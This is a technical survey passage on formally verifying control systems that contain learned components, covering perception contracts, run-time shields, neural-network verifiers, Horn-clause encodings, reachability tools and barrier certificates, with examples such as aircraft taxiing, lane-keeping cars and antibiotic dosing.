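*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental system that steers aeroplanes along airport taxiways. Its learned component, TaxiNet, is a 24-layer network that takes a camera image and estimates the plane's heading and distance from the centre line. A hand-written controller steers by these estimates. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

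The model leaves out the camera and the network, and represents the controller and the plane as a finite-state machine. In the coarsest version, distance and heading each have three possible values, so the network has nine possible outputs. The controller can steer the plane straight, left or right.

Their algorithm computes the weakest assumption by working backwards from the error states:

1. It finds every state from which the plane can reach an error without any further estimate from the network, and treats those states as errors too. The network can't influence how the plane responds to a command, so its last chance to prevent the error came earlier.
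2. It forbids each estimate that leads into one of these states, given the positions and estimates so far.
3. It places no restriction on sequences that the controller and plane can never produce.

The resulting assumption is an automaton that accepts the safe sequences of positions and estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that the system is safe exactly when the network and camera together satisfy this assumption, so the assumption is unique.

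This is consistent with the estimate loop having two maximal contracts, because whether those contracts allow an answer does not depend on what came before it. If the contract may depend on the amount already spent, s, the weakest one forbids an answer only when s + e ≤ 100 and s + c > 100. It allows c = 1, e = 1 at any time and c = 2, e = 1 except at s = 99.

A condition on whole sequences is awkward to test on single images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also extract a separate requirement for each true position. For example, when the plane is between 2.7 and 8 metres off the line on one side, with a heading error between 11.66 and 35 degrees, the network may return any of three of the nine outputs, because all three make the controller turn left. Together these requirements are stricter than the weakest assumption but looser than demanding the correct output every time. The project's industrial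 partner was using them to help write requirements for the network.

The weakest assumption also refers to the plane's true position, which the system doesn't know at run time. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore computed a second assumption that uses only the estimates, to serve as a run-time monitor. In the coarsest model, the controller and plane have 99 states and this assumption has 7. In the finest, with 303 possible outputs, they have 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. Computing this larger assumption took 82 seconds on a laptop.

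An assumption of this kind would be useless for the estimate loop, because if a job's cost can be anything, the only safe estimates are those that make the loop skip the job. The method works for the taxiway because the model plane starts at a known position and obeys every command exactly, so the estimates determine the commands and the commands determine where the plane is. The monitor in the coarsest model has seven states, one for each safe combination of distance and heading, and in effect it calculates which combination the plane is in. A real plane that drifts in the wind would no longer match this calculation, and the guarantee would fail.

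The monitor may also stop the plane too often to be practical. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's errors on 11,108 images and used them to calculate the probability that the estimates would violate the assumption during a run. This probability approached 1 as the run got longer for both versions of the network they tried, though more slowly for the more accurate one.

### Perception contracts

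A perception contract relates the true state of a system's surroundings to a learned component's estimate of it, as M relates c to e. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues built an early version from data, safety requirements and analysis of the code that uses the estimates. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) define the contract through an invariant. They first prove the controller safe assuming it always sees the true values. The contract may then pair a true value with an estimate only if acting on that estimate preserves the invariant from every state with that true value.

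For the estimate loop and the invariant 0 ≤ s ≤ 100, the largest such contract is again "c ≤ e or e > 100". For a car, it can be much more complicated because it depends on every state in the invariant and on nonlinear equations of motion. Astorga and colleagues warn that a reasonable logic might not be able to express it, so they look for a simpler contract that preserves the invariant and contains every safe pair observed on a set of images.

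A learner and a checker build the contract together. The learner fits a decision tree that accepts all the observed pairs. The checker, an optimisation program called Gurobi, looks for an accepted pair that breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the learner adds it as a negative example and fits a new tree. The trees compare sums and differences of the variables with constants such as 0.163 and 0.859, and Astorga and colleagues doubt that a person could write them by hand.

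Astorga and colleagues applied the method to a simulated electric car that follows a lane and to a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. The car's original invariant required that a combined measure of its distance from the centre line and its heading error never increase. This was too strict for any real camera. When the car is almost centred, a tiny error can put its estimated position on the wrong side of the line, and the controller then steers it slightly away, which is harmless but violates the invariant. They relaxed the invariant to allow increases below a threshold, which made contracts possible near the centre.

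A larger invariant helped here, whereas a smaller one helped in the estimate loop. A larger invariant gives the system more acceptable states to end up in, but also more states from which every step has to be safe. An engineer may have to try both enlarging and shrinking the invariant.

Other failures were real and occurred when the car was near the edge of the road and pointing away from the centre. There, the network sometimes misread the image badly enough for the controller to drive the car off the road. No safe contract can contain those pairs, so in such regions the method covered only the safe images. The check was also not a complete proof, because Gurobi sometimes returned false counterexamples due to rounding and approximation, and Astorga and colleagues accepted a contract when these were the only counterexamples left.

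*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) excludes unsafe conditions from its safety claim. The contract gives a region around each true state in which the component's estimate should fall. A larger region contains more of the estimates but makes safety harder to prove. If the regions are too large for a proof, the algorithm splits the set of starting positions, narrows the range of lighting conditions and learns a new contract.

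The main test was a simulated aeroplane that lands by camera, starting 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point. For one set of starting positions, the algorithm found a contract and a range of lighting conditions after 12 refinements. All 30 simulated landings under those conditions met the requirement, while 8 of 10 under the rejected conditions violated it. Some of the rejected conditions were surprising, such as ordinary ambient light with the sun at certain angles, where glare made the runway markings too bright to detect. In a second test, with a racing drone, all 20 simulated flights inside the accepted conditions were safe and 19 of 20 outside them were not.

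The simulations support the choice of conditions, but the proof covers only a component whose estimates always stay within the contract. In the samples, 92.4% of estimates did so for the landing system and 72.4% for the drone. Li and colleagues point out that Păsăreanu's weakest assumption takes no account of the actual component. It describes every network that would be safe, whereas a perception contract is fitted to one particular network. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to stability, which requires the system to converge towards a desired state as well as avoid bad ones.

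Instead of finding a weaker contract, one can change the controller so that it requires less of the component. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) proposes a map from each estimate to its possible error, which the controller can then allow for. In the estimate loop, suppose the component's estimate e is below a job's actual cost c by at most 10, so that c ≤ e + 10. If the guard tests s + e + 10 ≤ 100 instead of s + e ≤ 100, the loop is safe again, although it will reject some jobs that would have fit within the limit.

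In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) apply this idea to simulated cars with vision-based cruise control. From each estimate, their software infers a set of possible true states and passes the riskiest one to the controller. They tried it in 45 scenarios in which the uncorrected car had violated a safety requirement, and it prevented the violation in 33. The corrected cars took only 2.8% longer on average to complete the task. They learned the sets of possible states from data and suggest that the remaining 12 failures occurred because those sets did not always contain the true state.

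## How can a contract be established for an actual learned component?

Real components, such as Li and colleagues' landing system, sometimes break the contract that the loop's proof relies on. An engineer can try to address this in four ways. They can add code around the component to enforce the contract at run time, use a verifier to prove in advance that the network satisfies it, write the network itself as Horn clauses, or run tests to estimate how often the component breaks the contract.

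### Enforcing the contract at run time

If a contract involves only values that the loop can read before it acts, ordinary code can enforce it. The guard in the budget loop does this by rejecting bad proposals. A clamp instead replaces them with the nearest permitted value. For example, the loop could change every proposal a to the smaller of a and 100 − s − r, and the old invariant would still hold. A clamp works better for a fan speed, where the nearest permitted value is a sensible substitute, than for a purchase, where a partial payment doesn't buy the item.

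Rejecting a proposal works only if doing nothing is safe. A payment system can skip a purchase, but a server room keeps heating up while the loop waits for a better proposal. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, handles this situation with a complex controller that performs well, a simple fallback controller that engineers can prove safe, and a switch that decides which one acts.

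Suppose a room must stay at or below 30 degrees. Whatever the learned component does, the temperature T rises by at most 2 degrees per step, and full cooling lowers it by at least 1. The switch lets the learned component act while T ≤ 28 and otherwise applies full cooling:

- T ≤ 28 → Inv(T)
- Inv(T) ∧ T ≤ 28 ∧ T′ ≤ T + 2 → Inv(T′)
- Inv(T) ∧ T > 28 ∧ T′ ≤ T − 1 → Inv(T′)
- Inv(T) ∧ T > 30 → false

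The condition T ≤ 30 is an inductive invariant. From 28 degrees or below, one step reaches at most 30, and from between 28 and 30, full cooling brings the room to 29 or below. The switch has to act while the fallback can still keep the system safe. If it waited until the temperature passed 30, the component could take the room from 30 to 32 in one step.

Shielding checks individual actions. A program first uses a model of the system to calculate which actions are safe in each state, meaning that they lead only to states from which the system can stay safe. At run time, the shield blocks or replaces any other action. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) describes a way to derive such a check from an existing proof about a control envelope, a rule that permits many different actions. For a car following another car, the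 envelope always permits full braking, so the controller always has a permitted action.

These methods need no assumption about the learned component, but they rely on the model of everything else. If a heatwave can raise the room's temperature by 3 degrees in one step, the proof above no longer applies.

They also cannot enforce c ≤ e in the estimate loop, because the final cost c is unknown before the job runs. The loop can stop a job once its measured cost reaches e, but the bound this enforces depends on the meter's delay. If a job's cost rises by at most 2 per second and the meter is 3 seconds late, the job can cost up to e + 6 before it stops, so the loop enforces only c ≤ e + 6.

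### Allowing for an error margin

A contract with a margin is still useful, because the effect of the margin on the limit is easy to calculate. Suppose the estimate can be up to 5 too low, so that c ≤ e + 5. A job runs only if s + e ≤ 100, so afterwards the amount spent is

s + c ≤ s + e + 5 ≤ 105.

Spending can therefore reach 105 and no more. It does reach 105 if the first job has an estimate of 100 and costs 105.

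The loop needs to allow for the margin only once, however many jobs it runs, because it adds the true cost to s after each job. The next guard check therefore already includes any earlier error. Errors added up in the version of the loop that had no access to the true costs, because it kept a total of the estimates instead.

As before, tightening the guard by the margin, here to s + e ≤ 95, restores the limit of 100 but rejects some jobs that would have fit. With 60 spent, the tightened guard rejects a job whose estimate and true cost are both 38, although that job would have brought the total to only 98.

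If the error is proportional to e, the guard should scale e by the same factor. With c ≤ 1.1e, the original guard allows spending to reach 110, and the guard s + 1.1e ≤ 100 restores the limit of 100.

The calculation also assumes that the loop runs one job at a time. If it runs up to three at once and reserves each job's estimate, all three can overrun before the loop detects any overrun. Spending can then reach 115, so the guard has to keep spending plus reserved estimates at or below 85.

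### Proving the contract with a neural-network verifier

Everything so far assumes the margin of 5. For a neural network, one can try to prove such a bound before deployment with a verifier. The user supplies a network f, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe the task as deciding whether Q(f(x)) holds for every input x that satisfies P. The verifier looks for an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, and it proves the property if it can show that no such input exists.

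The contract c ≤ e does not fit this form directly, because c is neither an input nor an output of the network. The user has to supply a formula that bounds the cost using the job's description. Suppose a job processes d gigabytes, with d between 0 and 20, and the provider charges at most 4 per gigabyte plus a fixed fee of 2. If the verifier proves that f(d) ≥ 4d + 2 for every such d, then c ≤ 4d + 2 ≤ f(d) = e, so the contract holds. But an engineer who knows this formula could put 4d + 2 in the guard and would not need the network for safety.

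Offline verification is more useful when the right answer can be computed, but only slowly or with a lot of memory. The *NN4Sys* benchmarks in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, include networks that predict where a database stores a record or how many rows a query will return. The verifier checks that the prediction error stays within a bound. Verification also suits networks that choose an action whose effects an engineer can model, such as steering a car.

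Establishing a contract is difficult because there are many cases inside a network. Most of these networks use ReLU units, each of which calculates a weighted sum z and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and two units, ReLU(2x − 1) and ReLU(1 − 2x), whose sum is the output y, and we want to know whether y can exceed 1.5.

Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so bounding them separately shows only that y is at most 2. The verifier then splits the problem into cases. If 2x − 1 is positive, the second unit outputs 0, so y = 2x − 1, which is at most 1. Otherwise the first unit outputs 0, so y = 1 − 2x, which is also at most 1. Two cases are enough here, but a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ. Cordeiro and colleagues note that verification is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no known method is fast on all of them. The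 best verifiers compute tight bounds on graphics processors so that they need fewer splits.

These tools compete every year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams, and eleven took part in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers describe as "vibe-coded", came second with 3,108.

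The network sizes in these competitions can be misleading for control loops, because a contract has to hold for every input that the loop might send. One benchmark uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the verifier only has to determine whether small changes to the pixels of a particular image can alter the answer. Teuber and colleagues point out that verifiers for small regions sometimes handle hundreds of thousands of ReLU units while covering only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Their own largest network, which they checked over its full input range, had 270 ReLU units.

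Even questions about small regions can take too long to answer. Ladner and colleagues describe a trial of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that were trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, it left 2,994 of 60,000 questions unanswered, including 14% of the questions about one network. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are even harder to verify. The competition's two vision transformers have only two and three layers, and the benchmark's designers simplified them to make verification practical.

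A verifier can also be wrong. In 2026, the competition recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with 1 from α,β-CROWN. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false claim of safety is harder to detect. To help with this, a verifier can produce a proof that a separate program can check. The verifier Marabou can do this, although its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic and so has its own rounding errors. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a second, slower checker that uses exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

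### From one call to every iteration

A verifier checks a single call to the network, and the loop's invariant extends the result to every iteration. Teuber and colleagues' method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope already proved safe, together with its invariant. It then uses a verifier to check whether the network ever chooses an action outside the envelope in a state that satisfies the invariant. If the network never does, the system with the network in control is safe for unlimited time. VerSAILLE makes the same check as the shield described earlier, but for all actions in advance rather than for each action as it occurs.

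The envelope for a moving vehicle involves multiplication and other nonlinear arithmetic, which standard verifiers do not accept. Teuber and colleagues built a second tool, Mosaic, that divides the verification question into linear ones and then checks any apparent counterexample exactly. For one aircraft problem, Mosaic needed 19,000 linear questions, while a simple division could have produced up to 39 trillion.

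That problem concerned networks that generate advisories for pilots on avoiding a collision by climbing or descending. Each network had six layers of 45 units. Teuber and colleagues tested eight cases, one for each previous advisory, with the other aircraft in level flight. They proved two cases safe in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, and cataloguing all the dangerous regions took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per case. In one example, an advisory to climb followed by one to descend led to a near collision six seconds later. Teuber and colleagues also found counterexamples in the two cases they had proved safe for level flight when they allowed the other aircraft to climb or descend. They suggest using the catalogue to retrain a network or to design a fallback controller.

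Teuber and colleagues joined the network proof and the envelope proof by hand. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues present a language of the same name for specifying neural networks, which lets a computer connect the two proofs. The proof that the loop is safe under the contract stays separate from the proof that the network meets the contract. The user writes the contract once, and Vehicle translates it into a training objective, queries for Marabou, and a statement for an interactive theorem prover, a program in which a person constructs a proof and the computer checks each step.

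Their example is a car on a road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind that changes by at most 1 per step. The car measures its distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. Its network f receives the current reading x₀ and the previous reading x₁, and returns a change in sideways velocity. The contract says that if both readings are within 3.25 of the centre, then

−1.25 < f(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁ < 1.25.

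The contract comes from the equations of motion. With perfect sensors and a steady wind, f + 2x₀ − x₁ would be the car's next position, because 2x₀ − x₁ continues its last movement and f corrects it. The contract keeps this value strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. Sensor errors can shift the actual position from it by up to 0.75, since the current reading counts twice, and changes in the wind by up to 1. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, so the car stays on the road. The next two readings will again be within 3.25 metres of the centre, so the argument repeats for every step.

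*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) extends Vehicle from one theorem prover to four and proves the car safe in each. None of the four provers checks the network itself, so the user has to trust Marabou and Vehicle for that. In Rocq, for instance, the contract appears as an axiom, which the prover accepts without proof.

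### The drug-dosing study

The most realistic application of Vehicle is a simulated device that gives patients the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys if its concentration gets too high. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units to choose each dose from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They wanted to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe level, however many doses the device gives.

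In the model, the concentration from a single dose rises to a peak and then falls. The device waits at least as long as a dose takes to peak before giving another, so the concentration from earlier doses is no longer rising when a new dose is given. The contract therefore requires that the current concentration plus the new dose's peak not exceed the safe level. If each dose meets this contract, the total stays within the limit until the next dose, so the invariant is that the concentration never exceeds the safe level.

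The curve contains exponentials, but its peak is proportional to the dose, so the contract is linear and Marabou can check it. For the example patient in the code that Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues published, the peak is about 0.0415 times the dose and the safe level is 30. If the current concentration is 20, the contract permits doses up to about 241. Marabou confirmed that the network always meets the contract, and Sirman and colleagues used Rocq to prove that the contract keeps the patient safe.

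The result has several conditions. Marabou does not support strict inequalities, so Sirman and colleagues split the contract in two. When the concentration is within 1% of the limit, the revised contract requires a dose below a tiny threshold, which the proof counts as zero. A real device would have to round such doses down to zero. The proof also counts only the drug that the device gives, not any already in the patient's blood at the start.

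Marabou checked the network only for inputs within set limits, such as temperatures between 36.5 and 40 degrees. If a patient's temperature rises to 41, the network may return an unverified dose, so the loop needs a guard that hands such cases to a clinician. Sirman and colleagues trained the network on simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats infections. The safety proof is little evidence that it treats them well, because a network that never gave a dose would also be safe.

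### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

Most verifiers model networks in real arithmetic, but computers run them in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. Cordeiro and colleagues describe research that found rounding-related counterexamples to properties verifiers had proved. Other researchers constructed networks with backdoors that cannot be detected without modelling the rounding.

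Rounding also makes the order of operations matter, since a + (b + c) can differ slightly from (a + b) + c. ONNX, the standard file format for exchanging networks, does not specify this order, and a graphics processor may use a different one from the verifier's. Some software also merges layers to save time, which changes the calculation again. The 2026 competition had a rule for counterexamples that violate a property on one machine but not on another. If the reference machine's output missed the violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample kept its points, but its answer did not count as evidence against a tool that had proved the property.

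An error margin can cover these differences if someone can bound them. Suppose c ≤ e holds for the network that the verifier analysed, and the deployed estimator always returns a value within 0.01 of that network's output. The deployed estimator then satisfies c ≤ e + 0.01, so a guard of s + e ≤ 99.99 keeps spending within 100. The bound is hard to find, especially when the network's input comes from a camera. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 6% difference in accuracy once camera noise and image processing are included.

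Many networks now run with small integers, often 8 bits wide, to save memory and power. Integer arithmetic avoids some rounding problems, but these networks need different verification methods from those used for real numbers.

Most networks also receive scaled inputs. In the car example, a reading of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625, and a proof that used the wrong scale would not apply to the actual car. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues include the scaling in the specification, so that engineers can write the contract in metres and Vehicle does the conversion. Yes-or-no inputs cause a milder problem. Engineers usually encode them as 0 or 1 but let the verifier consider every value in between, because separate cases slow it down. A proof over the whole range is still valid for 0 and 1, but the verifier may report a counterexample at a value such as 0.97, which the real input never takes.

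Finally, someone may retrain the network after the proof. Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network's file, and with the theorem prover Agda, the proof fails if the file changes. Vehicle's newer connection to Isabelle/HOL, another prover, lacks this check.

### Writing the network as Horn clauses

An engineer could avoid a separate verifier by describing the network in the same clauses as the loop. The small network with two ReLU units needs only two:

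- 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 ∧ 2x − 1 ≥ 0 → Net(x, 2x − 1)
- 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 ∧ 2x − 1 < 0 → Net(x, 1 − 2x)

These clauses describe the network exactly, apart from rounding. But the encoding needs one clause for each combination of active units, so it quickly becomes impractical for larger networks. Giving each layer its own relation keeps the number of clauses down, but the solver still has to deal with the combinations.

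In *Practical Analysis of Neural Networks Using Constraints Solving*, Beyene and Sahu (2022) used a summary of the network instead of its weights. For a simulated self-driving car with a large vision network, they used an existing tool to extract if-then rules about the speed it chooses. The rules use the positions, speeds and directions of nearby vehicles and ignore the rest of the camera image. Depending on the driving scenario, the tool extracted between 1,382 and 12,414 rules, averaging about 14 to 20 conditions per rule. The Horn solver took between 123 and 2,575 seconds.

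This network is far larger than those in the VerSAILLE or vancomycin studies, but a proof about the rules applies to the network only if the rules include everything the network can do. Beyene and Sahu do not report how often the rules and the network agree. If the rules miss a case in which the network chooses a dangerous speed, the car may look safe when it is not, as the budget loop did without its Settle clause. The solver answered "satisfiable" in two of the four scenarios and "unsatisfiable" in the other two, but Beyene and Sahu do not explain which answer means that the car avoids collisions. They describe the work as a first step.

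### Estimating how often the contract fails

When a component is too large to verify, or estimates something nobody has a formula for, the remaining option is to run it on past jobs and count how many violate the contract. If 3,000 randomly chosen jobs produce no violations, the true failure rate is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

The engineer can also use the same data to set the margin. Suppose there are records of 999 jobs, and the margin is the largest underestimate among them. If the next job is drawn in the same way as the others, its underestimate has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the margin.

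The proof still shows that a run stays within the limit as long as every estimate meets the contract. With a failure rate of 0.1% per job, the chance of at least one contract violation in 100 jobs is at most 10%. This bound grows with each job and reaches 100% at 1,000 jobs, so the guarantee no longer covers runs of every length.

The loop can also make failures more likely to matter. Suppose it has spent 98 and receives 1,000 jobs that cost 50 each. The component estimates 999 of them correctly, and the loop skips those. It estimates the last one at 0, so the loop runs that job, bringing total spending to 148. The component failed on only 0.1% of the jobs, including the only one that ran. Wan and colleagues found the same problem with retries. An engineer can limit this risk by capping the number of jobs the loop considers for each budget.

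Test data can also miss rare conditions. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a simulated airship in random winds, and it performed very well in tests. They then used their verifier to show that the network was unsafe in large parts of the input space, because certain unlikely winds could make it fail.

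## When does another proof method suit the system better?

Guards and contracts separate the proof of the loop from the details of the learned component. This works well when a short condition on the component's output is enough for safety, as with a spending limit. It works less well when a network steers a car around obstacles, because the safety of a turn depends on the car's position, its speed and the network's steering commands over the next several steps. A contract for such a loop could be almost as complicated as the network.

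Physical motion is also a problem for Horn-clause solvers, which are strongest on linear arithmetic in discrete steps. In a common test model of a car, for example, the horizontal position changes at the rate v cos θ, where v is the speed and θ the heading. An engineer would have to approximate this equation and bound the error. Some other methods work with the network or the physics directly.

### Analysing the program and the network together

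*Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2021) combines an analyser for C programs with one for neural networks. Both analysers use abstract interpretation, which tracks sets of possible values through a program instead of individual runs. At a loop, the analysis enlarges these sets until another iteration adds no new values, and the final sets form an inductive invariant.

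Suppose a network reads a car's speed and returns a change of −1, 0 or 1. The program never lets the speed fall below 0, and we want to prove that the speed never exceeds 10. If the network could return any of these values at any speed, the car could keep speeding up. In the combined analysis, the program analyser sends the network analyser the speeds that can occur and receives the possible outputs for those speeds. If the network never returns 1 at speed 10, the analysis can detect this and prove the limit without a handwritten contract.

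The sets have to be precise enough, though. If the program analyser sends the network the whole speed range, 0 to 10, at once, the network's possible outputs are −1 to 1, and the speed seems able to reach 11. Treating speed 10 separately from speeds 0 to 9 solves this. Christakis and colleagues had a similar problem with their program's directions, numbered 0 to 7. A single range that contains directions 1 and 7 also contains every direction in between, so they used a representation that can store several ranges.

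The method was tested on 26 variants of Racetrack, in which a vehicle has to reach a goal on a grid without hitting an obstacle. The controller is about 400 lines of C, and the network has 14 inputs, 9 outputs and 64 units in each hidden layer. A run lasts at most 50 steps. To make the task harder, in some variants the controller can randomly ignore the network's acceleration when the vehicle is more than three cells from an obstacle. Others allow any acceleration to which the network might assign a confidence above 0.25, instead of only the one with the highest confidence. Either change makes the number of possible runs grow exponentially.

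When Christakis and colleagues let the network return any value, the program analyser could not prove crash avoidance from a single start cell. The combined analysis, with well-trained networks, proved that the vehicle always reaches the goal without crashing from these numbers of start cells:

| Map | Start cells | Proved, accelerations sometimes ignored | Proved, network choice uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
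| Small | 233 | 216 (93%) | 170 (73%) |
| Big | 549 | 455 (83%) | 109 (20%) |
| Ring | 695 | 499 (72%) | 195 (28%) |

For the proved cells, the proof covers the whole run despite the 50-step limit, because a run ends at the goal. The other cells may still be safe, because the analysis may have included runs that cannot happen. It also does not produce a specific crash for an engineer to examine.

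The table shows results with DeepSymbol as the network analyser, and a second analyser, Eran, gave similar results. In the first set of results, the analysis with DeepSymbol took 12 to 19 minutes per start cell on average. In a separate test with a less well-trained network, the controller simulated a few moves ahead and reversed the acceleration if the simulation predicted a crash. This guard made some additional cells provable, but simulating three moves ahead raised the average time from 28 to 107 minutes because the analysis had to cover every extra call to the network.

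### Reachability tools for physical systems

Racetrack runs on a grid, but a pendulum or an aircraft moves according to differential equations. When a network controls such a system, reachability tools calculate where the system can go over a fixed period. They start with a set of initial states and bound the network's outputs over that set. They then use the differential equations to enclose every state that the system can reach before the next control step, and this enclosure becomes the starting set for that step. If no enclosure touches a bad state, the system is safe for that period.

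Each enclosure must contain every value that can occur, so it usually also contains some that can't, and this excess can grow quickly. Suppose a number x starts between −1 and 1, and at each step the network adds −x/2 to it. The true range halves at each step. But a tool that stores only the ranges of x (−1 to 1) and the network's output (−0.5 to 0.5) computes a new range of −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, its range is about −58 to 58, while the true range is about −0.001 to 0.001. Good tools record how the output depends on x, which slows this growth but rarely eliminates it.

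ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, point out that making a controller act more often can shrink the region that a tool can prove safe, even though it usually improves performance. The controller takes more steps in the same period, and each step adds error.

Researchers compare these tools every year. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmark systems, with deadlines ranging from under a second to 40 seconds. None of the networks has more than a thousand units or more than five hidden layers. The tool CORA attempted 23 test cases. It proved 14, found violations in 7 and could not decide 2. One of the 14 proofs, for a pole balanced on a cart, covers less than 3% of the intended starting region by volume. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so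 a ten-second run has 500 control steps.

Proving that a system meets even a short deadline can take a lot of computation. For a double pendulum, the tool JuliaReach took almost 14 minutes to prove a requirement that covers one second of motion, after dividing the starting region into 72 boxes. Training a network to tolerate small changes in its inputs can make verification easier. CORA needed 2.3 seconds to verify a network trained this way to steer a robot past an obstacle, compared with 412 seconds for an ordinary one.

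No tool solved the original spacecraft docking problem, in which the craft must obey a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. Simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's enclosures grew until they were useless. JuliaReach succeeded only when the range of initial speeds was halved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit, since the craft's motion and the network are relatively simple.

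When a tool finds a violation, it can return a specific run that shows it. CORA simulates random runs and, if one breaks the requirement, repeats it with guaranteed error bounds to rule out a numerical mistake. The verdict still depends on how the system is modeled. For a single pendulum, three tools modeled the controller as updating every 0.05 seconds and proved that it meets its requirement. The fourth, immrax, modeled it as updating continuously and found a violation with the same network.

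*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) calculates, for each state, how close the system would come to failure before the deadline if disturbances and sensor errors were as harmful as possible. This avoids passing enclosures from step to step. If the result is positive, the system cannot fail before the deadline. When the calculation is exact, the method also returns the disturbances and errors that cause a failure. For a neural network, the method usually has to bound the outputs, which keeps the result sound but makes it more cautious.

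Daggitt and colleagues' car in a crosswind has to stay on the road indefinitely, so a proof that holds only up to a fixed time limit is not enough. One way to remove the limit is to divide all possible states into a finite number of cells. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues did this for a version of the camera-guided taxiing system that Păsăreanu and colleagues studied. For each cell of positions and headings, they replaced the network with a linear formula plus an error range, and calculated which cells the plane could enter next. They followed these links until no new cells appeared. These cells form an inductive invariant, so the result has no time limit. However, the network in their model received 8-by-16-pixel images from an image generator, and a real camera may produce images that the generator never would.

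### Barrier certificates and controlled invariant sets

Control engineers use a version of the inductive invariant called a barrier certificate. It is a function B of the state that is at most 0 in every initial state and positive in every bad state, and the system must never move from a state with B ≤ 0 to one with B > 0. These three conditions are initiation, sufficiency and consecution for the invariant B ≤ 0. In continuous time, consecution becomes a condition on how fast B changes at the boundary, where B = 0.

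For example, suppose a car is d metres from a wall and moves v metres per step, and braking reduces v by 1 after each step. To stop, the car needs v + (v − 1) + … + 1 = v(v + 1)/2 metres. If the car always brakes, a suitable barrier is

B(d, v) = v(v + 1)/2 − d.

When the car has speed 4 and is 10 metres from the wall, B is 0. One step later, its speed is 3 and the distance is 6 metres, and B is still 0. If the car has passed the wall, the distance d is negative, so B is positive.

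The boundary of this invariant is a curve, although the steps use only addition and subtraction. If the top speed is 10, the linear condition d ≥ 10v also works, but it requires 40 metres at speed 4, four times what the car needs. A linear-arithmetic solver could approximate the curve more closely with several lines, while a barrier can describe the curve directly.

For complicated systems, a computer can search for the barrier. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a cycle in which a program trains a neural network on sampled states to act as the certificate. An SMT solver then checks the requirements over all states, using the full model of the system. As with perception contracts, any state where the requirements fail can become a new training example. The proof's soundness doesn't depend on the training, because the solver checks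 the result. The program can also train a controller at the same time, which is useful when no existing controller is easy to verify.

Results on the docking problem give some evidence for preferring certificates to reachability methods. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) report in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* that they obtained a provably safe controller for a version of the problem by using a certificate that combines safety with eventual arrival. Several reachability methods failed on their version.

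A failed search for a certificate does not show that the system is unsafe, because the training may have missed a valid one or the chosen form of certificate may be too simple. Sensor errors make the search harder. Lin and colleagues note that one type of barrier designed to tolerate such errors may not exist if the errors are large.

A controlled invariant set only requires that, from every state in the set, at least one available action keeps the system in the set. The controller need not always choose that action. The states with d ≥ v(v + 1)/2 form such a set for the car, since braking is always available. From an acceptable state outside the largest such set within the acceptable states, no controller can guarantee safety. For example, at speed 4 and distance 9, the car has not hit the wall, but no action can stop it in time. At run time, a shield like those in the previous section can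 keep the car in the set, whatever action the learned component outputs.

*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes the largest controlled invariant set for systems whose physics model includes a neural network. The network corrects an ordinary equation where the equation is inaccurate. The algorithm divides the states into boxes and classifies each box as inside the set, outside it, or undecided. Splitting boxes can shrink the undecided region.

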